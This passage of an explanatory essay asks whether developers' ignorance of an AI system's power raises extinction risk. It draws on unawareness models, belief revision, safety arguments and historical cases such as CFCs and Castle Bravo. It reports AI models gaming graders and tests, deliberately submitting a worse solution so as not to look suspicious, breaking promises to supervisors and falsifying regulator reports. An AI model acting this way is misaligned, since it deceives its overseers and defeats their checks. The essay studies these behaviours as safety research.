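Now suppose that a developer is unaware of the possibility of extinction. By requirement 3, the developer is unaware of this unawareness. By requirement 1, they don't know that they don't know about it. But requirement 2 makes "I don't know that I am unaware of this" true in every possible state of the world, and in the usual model people know whatever is true in every state. So the developer both knows and doesn't know the same thing. If E is the event, U stands for "is unaware of", K for "knows" and ¬ for "not", Schipper's version of the proof takes one line:

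U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

A model that satisfies all these conditions therefore contains no situation in which the developer is unaware of E.

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, dispute how much this proves, arguing that the usual models may fail for only one of three notions of awareness. Their objection is about which mathematics to use, and it doesn't change the practical difference between being unaware of a danger and dismissing it. A dismissive developer has an estimate of the risk, which evidence can change unless the estimate is exactly zero. If the developer puts the risk at one in a million, and then sees a test result that is 1,000 times more likely from a dangerous system than from a safe one, the estimate should rise to about one in 1,000. An unaware developer has no estimate to revise and might record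 the same result as a curious bug.

### What happens when someone notices a new possibility

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) sets out a rule for revising beliefs when the list of possibilities grows. It distinguishes three kinds of discovery. The first is a new consequence. Columbus had presumably considered drowning, turning back and reaching India, but he found a continent he had not considered. The second is a new act. Physicists who achieved a nuclear chain reaction found a new way to produce electricity and explosions. The third is a new link between things people already knew. French doctors in Panama had stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

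AI developers today are more like the French doctors than like Columbus, because they know about AI and have heard of extinction. An unaware developer has not connected their own product with the death of everyone. Karni and Vierø model a missing link like this as a possibility that the person could conceive of but had ruled out by giving it probability zero. Their theory therefore counts some cases that most people would call unawareness as cases of zero probability. Unlike ordinary updating, it allows that probability to become positive.

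Under their rule, the probability of the new possibility comes proportionally from all the old ones. Suppose a developer sees three possible outcomes of a release, then notices a fourth, extinction, and gives it 5%. Each old probability shrinks to 95% of what it was.

| Outcome of the release | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial success | 60% | 57% |
| Commercial failure | 30% | 28.5% |
| Minor accident | 10% | 9.5% |
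| Human extinction | Not considered | 5% |

Success is still twice as likely as failure. If the developer later ruled out extinction, ordinary Bayesian updating would restore the original probabilities, which is why Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism.

The rule does not determine the 5%. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) quote Karni and Vierø's statement that their theory "does not predict the probability of the new events". They add the assumption that the results of different acts are statistically independent. Under this assumption, the new event's probability determines all the others, but someone still has to supply that probability. Telling a developer that extinction is possible can therefore end their unawareness but still leave them dismissive of the danger.

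Keeping the old ratios isn't always reasonable either. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) notes that becoming aware of something is often informative in itself. If the developer thought of extinction because an engineer found the system copying itself to outside computers, a minor accident should now look more likely compared with success than it did before. Bayesians are usually cautious about revising beliefs, which roughly means they leave alone any belief that a new experience doesn't directly affect. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, asks whether this caution should also apply when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. In a talk on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argued that preserving the ratios is not right in general and defended a more restricted principle.

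Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani by splitting the process into two steps. People first revise their list of possibilities and only then extend their beliefs to it. This could help with the developer's table, where "commercial success" and "human extinction" are not mutually exclusive, since a product might sell very well for two years and then kill everyone. The developer would have to redraw the rows before adjusting any numbers.

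Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* counts people as aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. By this standard, an executive who signed a public statement about extinction in 2023 could still be unaware of that possibility during a product meeting through absent-mindedness. Its main example is a conservationist in Australia who wonders whether a moth will eat an invasive cactus but never considers that the moth might eat native plants instead. The real moth, released in the 1920s, did destroy the cactus, but other imported species became notorious failures.

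A conservationist who knew that record could not have deduced what the next species would do, but could have expected a surprise. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can rationally expect to become more aware, even though they can't predict what they will become aware of. In Karni and Vierø's (2016) formal version of this idea, a person holds beliefs about how likely they are to discover an unknown consequence and assigns a value to it in advance. An AI developer could likewise set aside some probability for abilities nobody has thought of, and release a system in stages so that the developer can still withdraw it. The developer still wouldn't know which test to run, and these precautions would help little if the system were already prepotent at the first stage.

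### Three cases that are hard to classify

Two firms may each release something harmless that becomes dangerous in combination, as Groups A and B do. Critch and Krueger would call this uncoordinated development, but it is less clear what each firm knew or expected. Schipper describes a similar gap in knowledge between a company's owner and a possible buyer. The owner knows of a lawsuit that might lower the company's value but has never thought of an invention that might raise it, while the buyer knows of the invention but has never thought of the lawsuit. If each AI firm knows only its own product, both are unaware of the combination, and the remedy is for someone to assess the products together. But if Group A built its system to adopt published algorithms, it could have expected one of them to supply the missing ability, without knowing which. If it accepted that AI in general is dangerous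 but assumed that its own system would stay weak, it misjudged the system, and there is a fair case for moving the event to type 1b.

A company's safety team may know of a danger when its executives do not. A developer's state of mind matters because it affects the release, so the relevant state of mind is that of whoever makes the decision. If the warning never reached the executives, they were unaware or mistaken when they decided, even though the safety team knew of the danger. A direct line from the safety team to the executives might have helped, but more research would not have. Executives who read the warning and thought it absurd dismissed the risk, while those who believed it and proceeded disregarded it. Critch and Russell's story about wilful indifference is harder to classify than its label suggests. Employees of a fictional firm complain that nobody is checking whether its product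 benefits users, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because the auditors can't make sense of the system. The managers have been told of a possible harm but never given proof, so whether they are dismissive or indifferent depends on what they privately believe.

Finally, a team may release a system without running an easy test that would have revealed how powerful it was. Critch and Krueger would put this under type 1b, which expressly includes developers who never tried to assess their system. The ease of the test may well affect how much blame the team deserves, but it doesn't change what the team believed. If nobody on the team had thought of the danger, they were unaware of it. If they had thought of it but assumed this system was too weak to pose it, they misjudged it. If they skipped the test because they suspected what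 it would show, they already believed the risk was substantial, and they belong with the developers who disregard it.

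## Whether an unforeseen capacity makes a fatal outcome more likely

If a system would kill everyone no matter who released it, its developer's ignorance of the danger makes no difference to the outcome. To show that ignorance makes extinction more likely, Critch and Krueger need a reason to think the same system would be safer with a team that knew how powerful it was.

Their reason concerns safety work, which covers whatever a team does to make a system behave well and to limit the damage if it doesn't. The argument has four steps:

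1. A team that misjudges a system's power designs its safety work on false assumptions.
2. Safety work designed on false assumptions is more likely to fail.
3. Nobody can correct a failure in a system that humanity cannot stop.
4. So a system is more likely to cause human extinction if its developers fail to recognise its power.

Critch and Krueger use the human fragility argument to explain why an unstoppable, or "prepotent", system with faulty safety work is relatively likely to be misaligned, by which they mean that humans could not survive it. They conclude that unrecognized prepotence "comes with an increased likelihood of unrecognized misalignment". "Comes with" is weaker than "causes". Teams that miss their system's power might do worse safety work because of that mistake, or they might do poor work in general. In the second case the danger would be just as large, but warning them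 would help much less.

### Safeguards that work without knowledge of the stakes

Some safeguards can work against dangers their designers did not foresee. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch described a self-driving car trained in dry conditions that notices the rain is unlike anything in its training and pulls over. Its designers could build in this response to unfamiliar conditions without foreseeing rain. Critch and Russell discuss a similar safeguard for power, in which a system predicts how large the effects of its actions will be and avoids having more influence than its makers intended. If that worked, a system far more powerful than its makers thought would still limit its influence, and their mistake would do no harm. But Critch and Russell call these methods preliminary and say that few people have tried them in real-world settings.

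Other safeguards depend on the team accurately estimating how many people will use the system. Critch and Russell give the example of a bot that suggests a lunch break in Central Park. One person who follows the advice has a relaxing walk, but if a million copies give the same advice to a million people, the park becomes very crowded.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch calculates that if an AI operation takes place a million times and a single failure would be catastrophic, each operation must be 99.99994% safe to give even a 55% chance that none fails. A team that expected only 1,000 operations could reach the same 55% by making each one 99.94% safe. If the system then ran a million times at that standard, it would fail about 600 times on average, even if the team had worked carefully and met its own target.

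Step 1 therefore holds only for safeguards that a team adjusts to the harm it expects from the system.

### Alignment without fear of extinction

A company may also align its systems without anyone there fearing extinction, because customers don't want products that ignore what they ask for. *Senses of alignment by default* describes the view that ordinary commercial incentives are strong enough to prevent companies from deploying dangerously misaligned systems. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. If this is right, step 2 is doubtful, because a team could be wrong about its system's power and still have aligned it for commercial reasons.

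Critch accepts much of this. He told the Future of Life Institute that the industry will not neglect the problem of making one system do what one customer wants, "because it's so profitable". He expects it to neglect the problems that nobody is accountable for. As an analogy, he describes a patient who gets a large medical bill because nobody obtained the insurer's approval. The insurer, the doctor and the office staff all wanted the patient to get care, and none of them was clearly at fault. Critch thinks harm from many AI systems interacting could arise in the same way.

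He suspects that commercial alignment work could make matters worse. He rates preference learning, in which systems learn what people want, one out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety. In his view, progress in alignment lets companies deploy powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties on their use.

This is a good reason to doubt that the market will keep humanity safe, but it gives little support to the four-step argument. If extinction comes from interactions that nobody is responsible for, a team could recognise the full power of its own system and still not prevent extinction.

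Customers can only reward behaviour they can check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or downplaying problems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from leading companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

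Both companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent this behaviour but failed to. The failures were nowhere near fatal, and someone caught them. They are evidence that commercial pressure does not remove all misalignment, but not that the remaining misalignment would be deadly in a more powerful system.

### Whether alignment training carries over to stronger systems

Misjudging a system's power would matter less if the usual training methods kept working as systems grew stronger. One common method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that such training, applied to many different tasks, is very unlikely to produce a model that behaves well only to hide other aims.

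The blogger agarriga is also optimistic in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, though some of the post's evidence is mixed. Agarriga quotes research on training models to resist people who try to trick them into misbehaving, and calls the result "basically a wash". Attacks improved faster than this training did in all the models studied, but the researchers thought larger models might eventually give the defence an advantage.

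*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit gaps between the goal their designers specify and the goal those designers intend. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program earned the most points by going round in circles, crashing and catching fire as it went, so it never headed for the finish line.

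Hadshar also describes a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable systems strayed further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly. A sudden change would be especially dangerous for a team that underestimated its system, because a weaker version might have given no warning. But none of the cases Hadshar reviewed was catastrophic. To cause a catastrophe, a flaw would have to be subtle enough for the developers to release the system, and then have extreme effects.

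Companies have greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, tested models in four games that each contained a loophole. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Training can therefore teach a model to use a flaw its developers overlooked.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, examined what else this kind of training teaches. During training, an automated process called a grader scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes behaves the same as one that only maximises its score. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents such as news articles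 and internal memos. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

Researchers gave a coding task to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

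| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke the promise when they described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

What the model had learned about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version's rate was also close to 87% before the model received any of the invented documents. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. Later versions also sided with the grader more often on harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

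These results support step 2, because safety training and safety tests also involve grading. A model that has learned to please graders may do well in both, then behave differently once graders have no power over it. A prepotent system is an extreme case, since nobody can correct it. A team that wrongly expected to be able to correct its system might be relying on good behaviour that would end once the team could no longer correct it. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Schoen and colleagues that alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

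The experiment covered a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so it can't establish how a much stronger system would behave. It also doesn't show how o3 behaved after safety training. Later training might remove the tendency to please graders, or only hide it. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter calls this the biggest question but thinks the tendency is "definitely not completely undone".

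*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model in which more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If real training works the same way, the broad training that makes a system powerful could also make its good behaviour less reliable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes such motives as far from certain to arise. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw is acceptable there, may help keep it from learning to do so against their wishes. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores how a model's alignment before heavy reinforcement learning affects the result. A team that instilled good behaviour early might therefore get a safe system even if it didn't know how powerful the system would become.

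The recent findings are a good reason to doubt that methods tested on weaker systems will carry over to powerful ones without extra work. But a method that fails on powerful systems fails for every team that uses it, including a team that knows the danger. Step 2 therefore supports the conclusion only if better-informed teams have a better option. They could check for reward-seeking throughout training, as Højmark and colleagues recommend, or spend longer on safety before release. If no available method worked on a prepotent system, knowing about its power would help only by giving the team a reason not to release it.

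### Whether anyone could correct the failure

Step 3 is true by definition once a system is prepotent, but developers may be able to correct many failures before then. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who compares alignment to aviation safety. He argues that there is "no grand theory of why airplanes crash", so engineers patch little problems, and that AI developers will have to do the same.

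Fixing flaws after an accident works in aviation because people survive to investigate the crash and repair other aircraft. It could also work for AI while people can still switch the systems off. A team that didn't know its system was close to becoming unstoppable might leave a known flaw for the next update, then find that it could no longer install one. Had the team known, it would have had reason to repair every known flaw first or to halt the system.

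Recognizing the danger can therefore help a team even if its methods are no better than anyone else's, because the team then knows when it is running out of time to use them. This matters most for systems that gain their power after release, when the developers may still have months to act.

### How much of the danger is ignorance

The four steps give reasons to expect that ignorance adds to the danger, but they don't establish how much. Comparing teams that recognised the danger with teams that didn't could give a very misleading estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows.

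In each of 200 hypothetical worlds, one team builds a prepotent system. Half the teams are careful and half are careless. Careful teams recognise the danger 90% of the time, and careless teams 30% of the time. If the team is careful, humanity's chance of survival is 90% when the team recognises the danger and 80% when it doesn't. If the team is careless, the chances are 50% and 40%.

| | Team recognises the danger | Team does not recognise it |
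|---|---|---|
| Careful teams | 90 worlds, humanity survives in 81 | 10 worlds, humanity survives in 8 |
| Careless teams | 30 worlds, humanity survives in 15 | 70 worlds, humanity survives in 28 |
| All teams | 120 worlds, humanity survives in 96 (80%) | 80 worlds, humanity survives in 36 (45%) |

Informing any given team of the danger adds 10 percentage points to humanity's chances of survival. The gap in the bottom row between teams that recognise the danger and teams that don't is 35 points. The other 25 points arise because three-quarters of the teams that recognise the danger are careful, compared with one in eight of those that don't.

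Humanity dies out in 68 of the 200 worlds. Informing every team would save 8 of them. Making every careless team careful, without telling it anything new about its system, would save 40. In the other 20, humanity would die out even with a careful, well-informed team. On these numbers, ignorance makes extinction more likely, but carelessness causes most of the danger that seems to come from ignorance.

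Nobody knows the real numbers, and the result depends on two assumptions in the example. One is that ignorance lowers the chance of survival by the same 10 points for careful and careless teams. Step 1 suggests that the drop should be larger for careful teams, since they do more safety work that a false assumption could spoil. If the chance of survival with a careful team that missed the danger were 50% instead of 80%, informing that team would add 40 points. But only 10 of the 80 uninformed teams are careful, so the average gain from informing a team would rise from 10 points to about 14.

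The other assumption, that information never makes a careless team careful, matters more. Some teams may be careless only because they think little is at stake. If learning of the danger made one in four careless teams careful, informing a careless team would raise humanity's chance of survival from 40% to 60%, twice the gain in the original example. Other teams may be unaware of the danger because they were too careless to find out what their system could do. Telling them would do less good if they cared no more about the consequences than before. The amount of danger that better information could remove therefore depends largely on whether it makes developers more careful.

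## Inventors who did and did not foresee a worldwide danger

Nobody has yet built a prepotent AI, so evidence about how inventors handle a danger of that size must come from other technologies. Chemists, nuclear physicists and geneticists all faced possible large-scale dangers in the twentieth century, and they differed greatly in how much they knew about what they were making.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

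Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could burn, explode or poison people if they leaked. Around 1930 a team at General Motors led by the chemist Thomas Midgley found a replacement in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs don't burn, aren't toxic and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers soon put them in spray cans and foam rubber too. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) puts production of the two main CFCs at about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 and more than 800,000 in 1974.

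In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air all the way from England to Antarctica, but he wanted them only as tracers of how air moves. Two years later the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina began to investigate what eventually happens to the gas. Neither had any real experience of atmospheric chemistry. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, sets out what they concluded:

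1. Rain, visible light and oxidation do not remove CFCs, so the gas builds up in the lower atmosphere.
2. Over decades it drifts up to about 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then passes it to another oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine free to start again.
4. Each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules in this way.

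Industry was releasing about a million tonnes of CFCs a year, enough to threaten the ozone layer, which shields life on land from ultraviolet radiation. The inertness that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them last long enough to reach the stratosphere.

Midgley's team and the companies that followed were unaware of the danger. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, says in Environment & Society Portal's *A huge variety of possibilities* that people believed CFCs were "absolutely safe" and used them without analysing what the chlorine would do to ozone. The danger was hard to foresee in 1930, because scientists knew little about the chemistry of the stratosphere, but easier by the early 1970s. According to Schummer, Molina and Rowland needed only four months to identify it because other scientists had already published all the data.

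Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper made the industry aware of the danger to the ozone layer, but some in the industry dismissed it. According to EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, the chemical company DuPont took out a full-page advertisement in 1975 asking for more facts, and one of its senior officials soon afterwards called the ozone research "pure science fiction".

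The scientists who raised the alarm also failed to foresee the Antarctic ozone hole. In 1985 a British team reported that October ozone over its Antarctic station had fallen from more than 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, explains that this loss required five conditions at once, including air cold enough to form particles of ice and nitric acid. He was not surprised that nobody had predicted it.

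The outcome also depended on luck. Bromine destroys ozone much faster than chlorine does. In the published interview *Paul Crutzen*, Crutzen thinks that if industry had developed similar compounds with bromine, catastrophic ozone losses would have occurred everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before chemists had the knowledge or the instruments to identify the cause. He concludes that "mankind has been extremely lucky". Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) quotes the journalist Brad Plumer, who writes that bromine and chlorine were interchangeable as far as anyone could tell at the time.

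Crutzen's scenario assumes that companies would have sold bromine compounds on a similar scale, and a catastrophic loss of ozone might not have killed everyone. But the compounds are a strong example of a product whose makers could have done worldwide damage without suspecting it.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered a worldwide danger before they had a device to test. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the planet. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, estimated that the bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure this required. But Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* notes that the physicists could not rule out such a reaction, because nobody had measured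 how readily the relevant nuclei react.

In a secret 1946 report, LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller argued that the atmosphere would not ignite. They compared the rate at which a region of very hot air gains energy with the rate at which it loses energy, because a fire could spread only if the gains were larger. The air gains energy mainly from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. It loses energy through electrons, which pick up energy from the nuclei and radiate it as light. Most of this light escapes because air is so transparent to it.

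Where the three physicists lacked a measurement, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their physical size allows. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would require a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration. In a fireball of that size, collisions between hot electrons and light would drain away still more energy.

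The real safety margin was much larger than the low factor of 1.6 suggests, because the calculation used pessimistic assumptions. The report still ends by mentioning a remote chance that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and it calls further work "highly desirable". In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that even the oceans would not ignite unless they held about 20 times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as they do and a 20-million-megaton bomb went off in them.

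None of the four failures of foresight fits this team, who considered the danger, checked it and got the right answer. There is some doubt about how secure that answer was when they tested the first bomb in July 1945, because LA-602 dates from the following year. In a 1991 interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". But Teller wrote in an October 1945 letter that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing for the safety of a hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to exaggerate the contrast. At the test, the flash lasted so long that James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

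In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck gave a well-known account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. LA-602 contains no such probability, and comparing energy gains with energy losses doesn't produce one. In 1975 a magazine article revived the idea that ignition had been a real possibility, and Bethe publicly rebutted it. Compton may have had such a limit in mind, but Buck's story is poor evidence that anyone calculated the odds.

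### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. The bomb released 15 megatons, almost double the top of that range.

The designers misjudged the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that about 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers expected to feed the explosion. They assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would stay inert, but neutrons from the explosion turned it into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* recounts that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese trawler, one of whose fishermen died.

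Everyone involved in Bravo knew that hydrogen bombs were dangerous, but they misjudged the power of this one. Bravo never threatened humanity's survival. It is relevant here because its designers were leading experts in a mature science and had every reason to be careful, yet the bomb's yield still fell outside the range they gave. Earlier tests had not exposed the error because Bravo was the first American hydrogen bomb with solid fuel.

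Los Alamos, the laboratory that produced LA-602, also designed Bravo. LA-602 assumed the worst about nitrogen because a measurement was missing, whereas Bravo's designers assumed that lithium-7 would have no effect. LA-602 estimated an upper limit on a danger, while Bravo's designers wanted a realistic forecast. But people then relied on that forecast to decide who was at a safe distance.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

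In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, Robert Pollack and several other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might infect laboratory workers and give them cancer. Berg stopped before putting the DNA into the bacteria.

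In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called on scientists to halt certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference had discussed them, and researchers around the world did so. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk, and they described four levels of containment. Researchers would also use bacteria that could not survive in nature, so that an escape would do little harm. They ruled out a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

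These biologists foresaw a possible danger and paused while they found out whether it was real. According to a 1978 report in the US government's Federal Register, the hazard to the general public was too slight to matter in practice. The pause may have been unnecessary, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and it delayed the research only briefly.

The biologists also had an easier task than a company with a product to sell, because private money became important mainly after the conference. Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer later wrote that openness had helped scientists avoid restrictive laws, so caution also served their interests.

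### When the safety argument may be wrong

Bravo is one of the examples that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use to explain why a very small estimate of risk deserves suspicion. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

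P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The first term covers the case in which the report is right, and the second covers the case in which it contains a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues suppose a one in 1,000 chance of such a flaw and, if there is one, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, which makes the second term one in a million. The first term is about one in a billion. The total is therefore just over one in a million, roughly 1,000 times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

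One in 1,000 is not an especially harsh view of experts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers never face retraction. They separate three ways to go wrong:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
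- The theory may be adequate but the model leaves something out, as Bravo's designers left out the reactions of lithium-7.
- Someone may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

The formula can also be applied to Compton's supposed limit of three in a million. As an invented example, the physicists' argument might have ruled out ignition if it was sound, but had a one in 100 chance of being seriously flawed. If the chance of ignition given a flaw was one in 1,000, the risk would have been one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. To get below that limit, Compton would have needed good reason to trust the argument itself, and checking by independent experts is one way to get it.

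Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. One safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to measure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, which is more confidence than any chain of human reasoning can support.

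Several independent arguments can give more assurance than one. Physicists argued that any black holes made by the Geneva collider should evaporate at once. They added that a black hole that didn't evaporate should also keep its electric charge, and that charged black holes made by natural cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. Even if both arguments were wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

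Critics often object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, so refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for the pencil, but it helps less where people disagree about whether a mechanism is plausible, as they do about AI.

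Suppose an AI company assesses the chance that a new model causes extinction as one in 10 million. The table applies the formula to invented figures for how much the company should trust that assessment.

| Chance of a serious flaw in the assessment | Chance of extinction if it is flawed | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
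| 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 7 million |

Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to end humanity, whatever the tests find, will choose a figure like the one in the bottom row, and the correction will barely matter. So the formula can't settle how dangerous AI is. But a company that applies it can't treat a tiny number in a safety report as the whole risk unless it can also defend its estimate of the risk if the report is wrong.

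The correction has little effect on people who already expect a high risk. In Ord and colleagues' example, it might raise an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and accepts that they rest on expert judgement, as risk estimates often must. The formula is therefore most useful when people dismiss the risk, or misjudge it because they rely on a reassuring assessment.

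### How far the cases apply to AI

Humanity's survival of every invention so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone. Near misses and smaller disasters leave witnesses, so the ozone hole and the fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test are better evidence of how inventors go wrong than humanity's survival is.

This bias once affected an official safety case. Physicists had defended the New York collider partly by noting that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that observers will always find their own planet intact, however rare such planets are. They corrected the argument by considering when planets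 form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed fairly late. Their estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger. Nobody can make a similar correction for AI, because there are no other civilisations whose inventions people can examine.

Schummer observes that disasters get far more public attention than the intricate work of avoiding them, and hardly anyone remembers the many chemicals that turned out to be harmless. Forgetting these successes makes inventors look too careless, although the past also looks too safe because the record contains no extinctions. People remember these four cases because they are striking, so the cases can't show how often developers fail to foresee a danger. But they do show that competent people can overlook a threat to the whole planet for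 more than 40 years, and that experts who know a device is dangerous can still badly underestimate it.

The ignition problem is the most encouraging of the four cases and probably the least like AI. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could list the ways hot air gains and loses energy, and put an upper limit on a reaction that nobody had measured. AI developers have no equation that predicts what a neural network will be able to do after training, and no agreed worst case to use instead. When a company says it has checked for the danger, its check is therefore much weaker than the one the bomb physicists made.

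The leading AI companies are more like the designers of Bravo than the makers of CFCs, because several heads of AI companies have publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction. Bravo's designers also accepted that they were working with something dangerous, but they relied on experience with earlier devices and made a new one that differed in a way they thought unimportant.

People had time to correct even the worst of these mistakes. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict CFCs, more than half a century after their introduction, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering because factories could stop making them. People could not correct the deployment of a prepotent AI this way, because humanity would be unable to stop it.

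## Why testing can miss what a system is able to do

AI developers can miss a dangerous ability in a new model even if they use every usual method of estimating what it can do. Before training, they forecast its abilities from how earlier models performed. Once they have the model, they run capability evaluations on it and may invite outside testers to run more. After release, they monitor what it does.

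### How developers estimate a system's power

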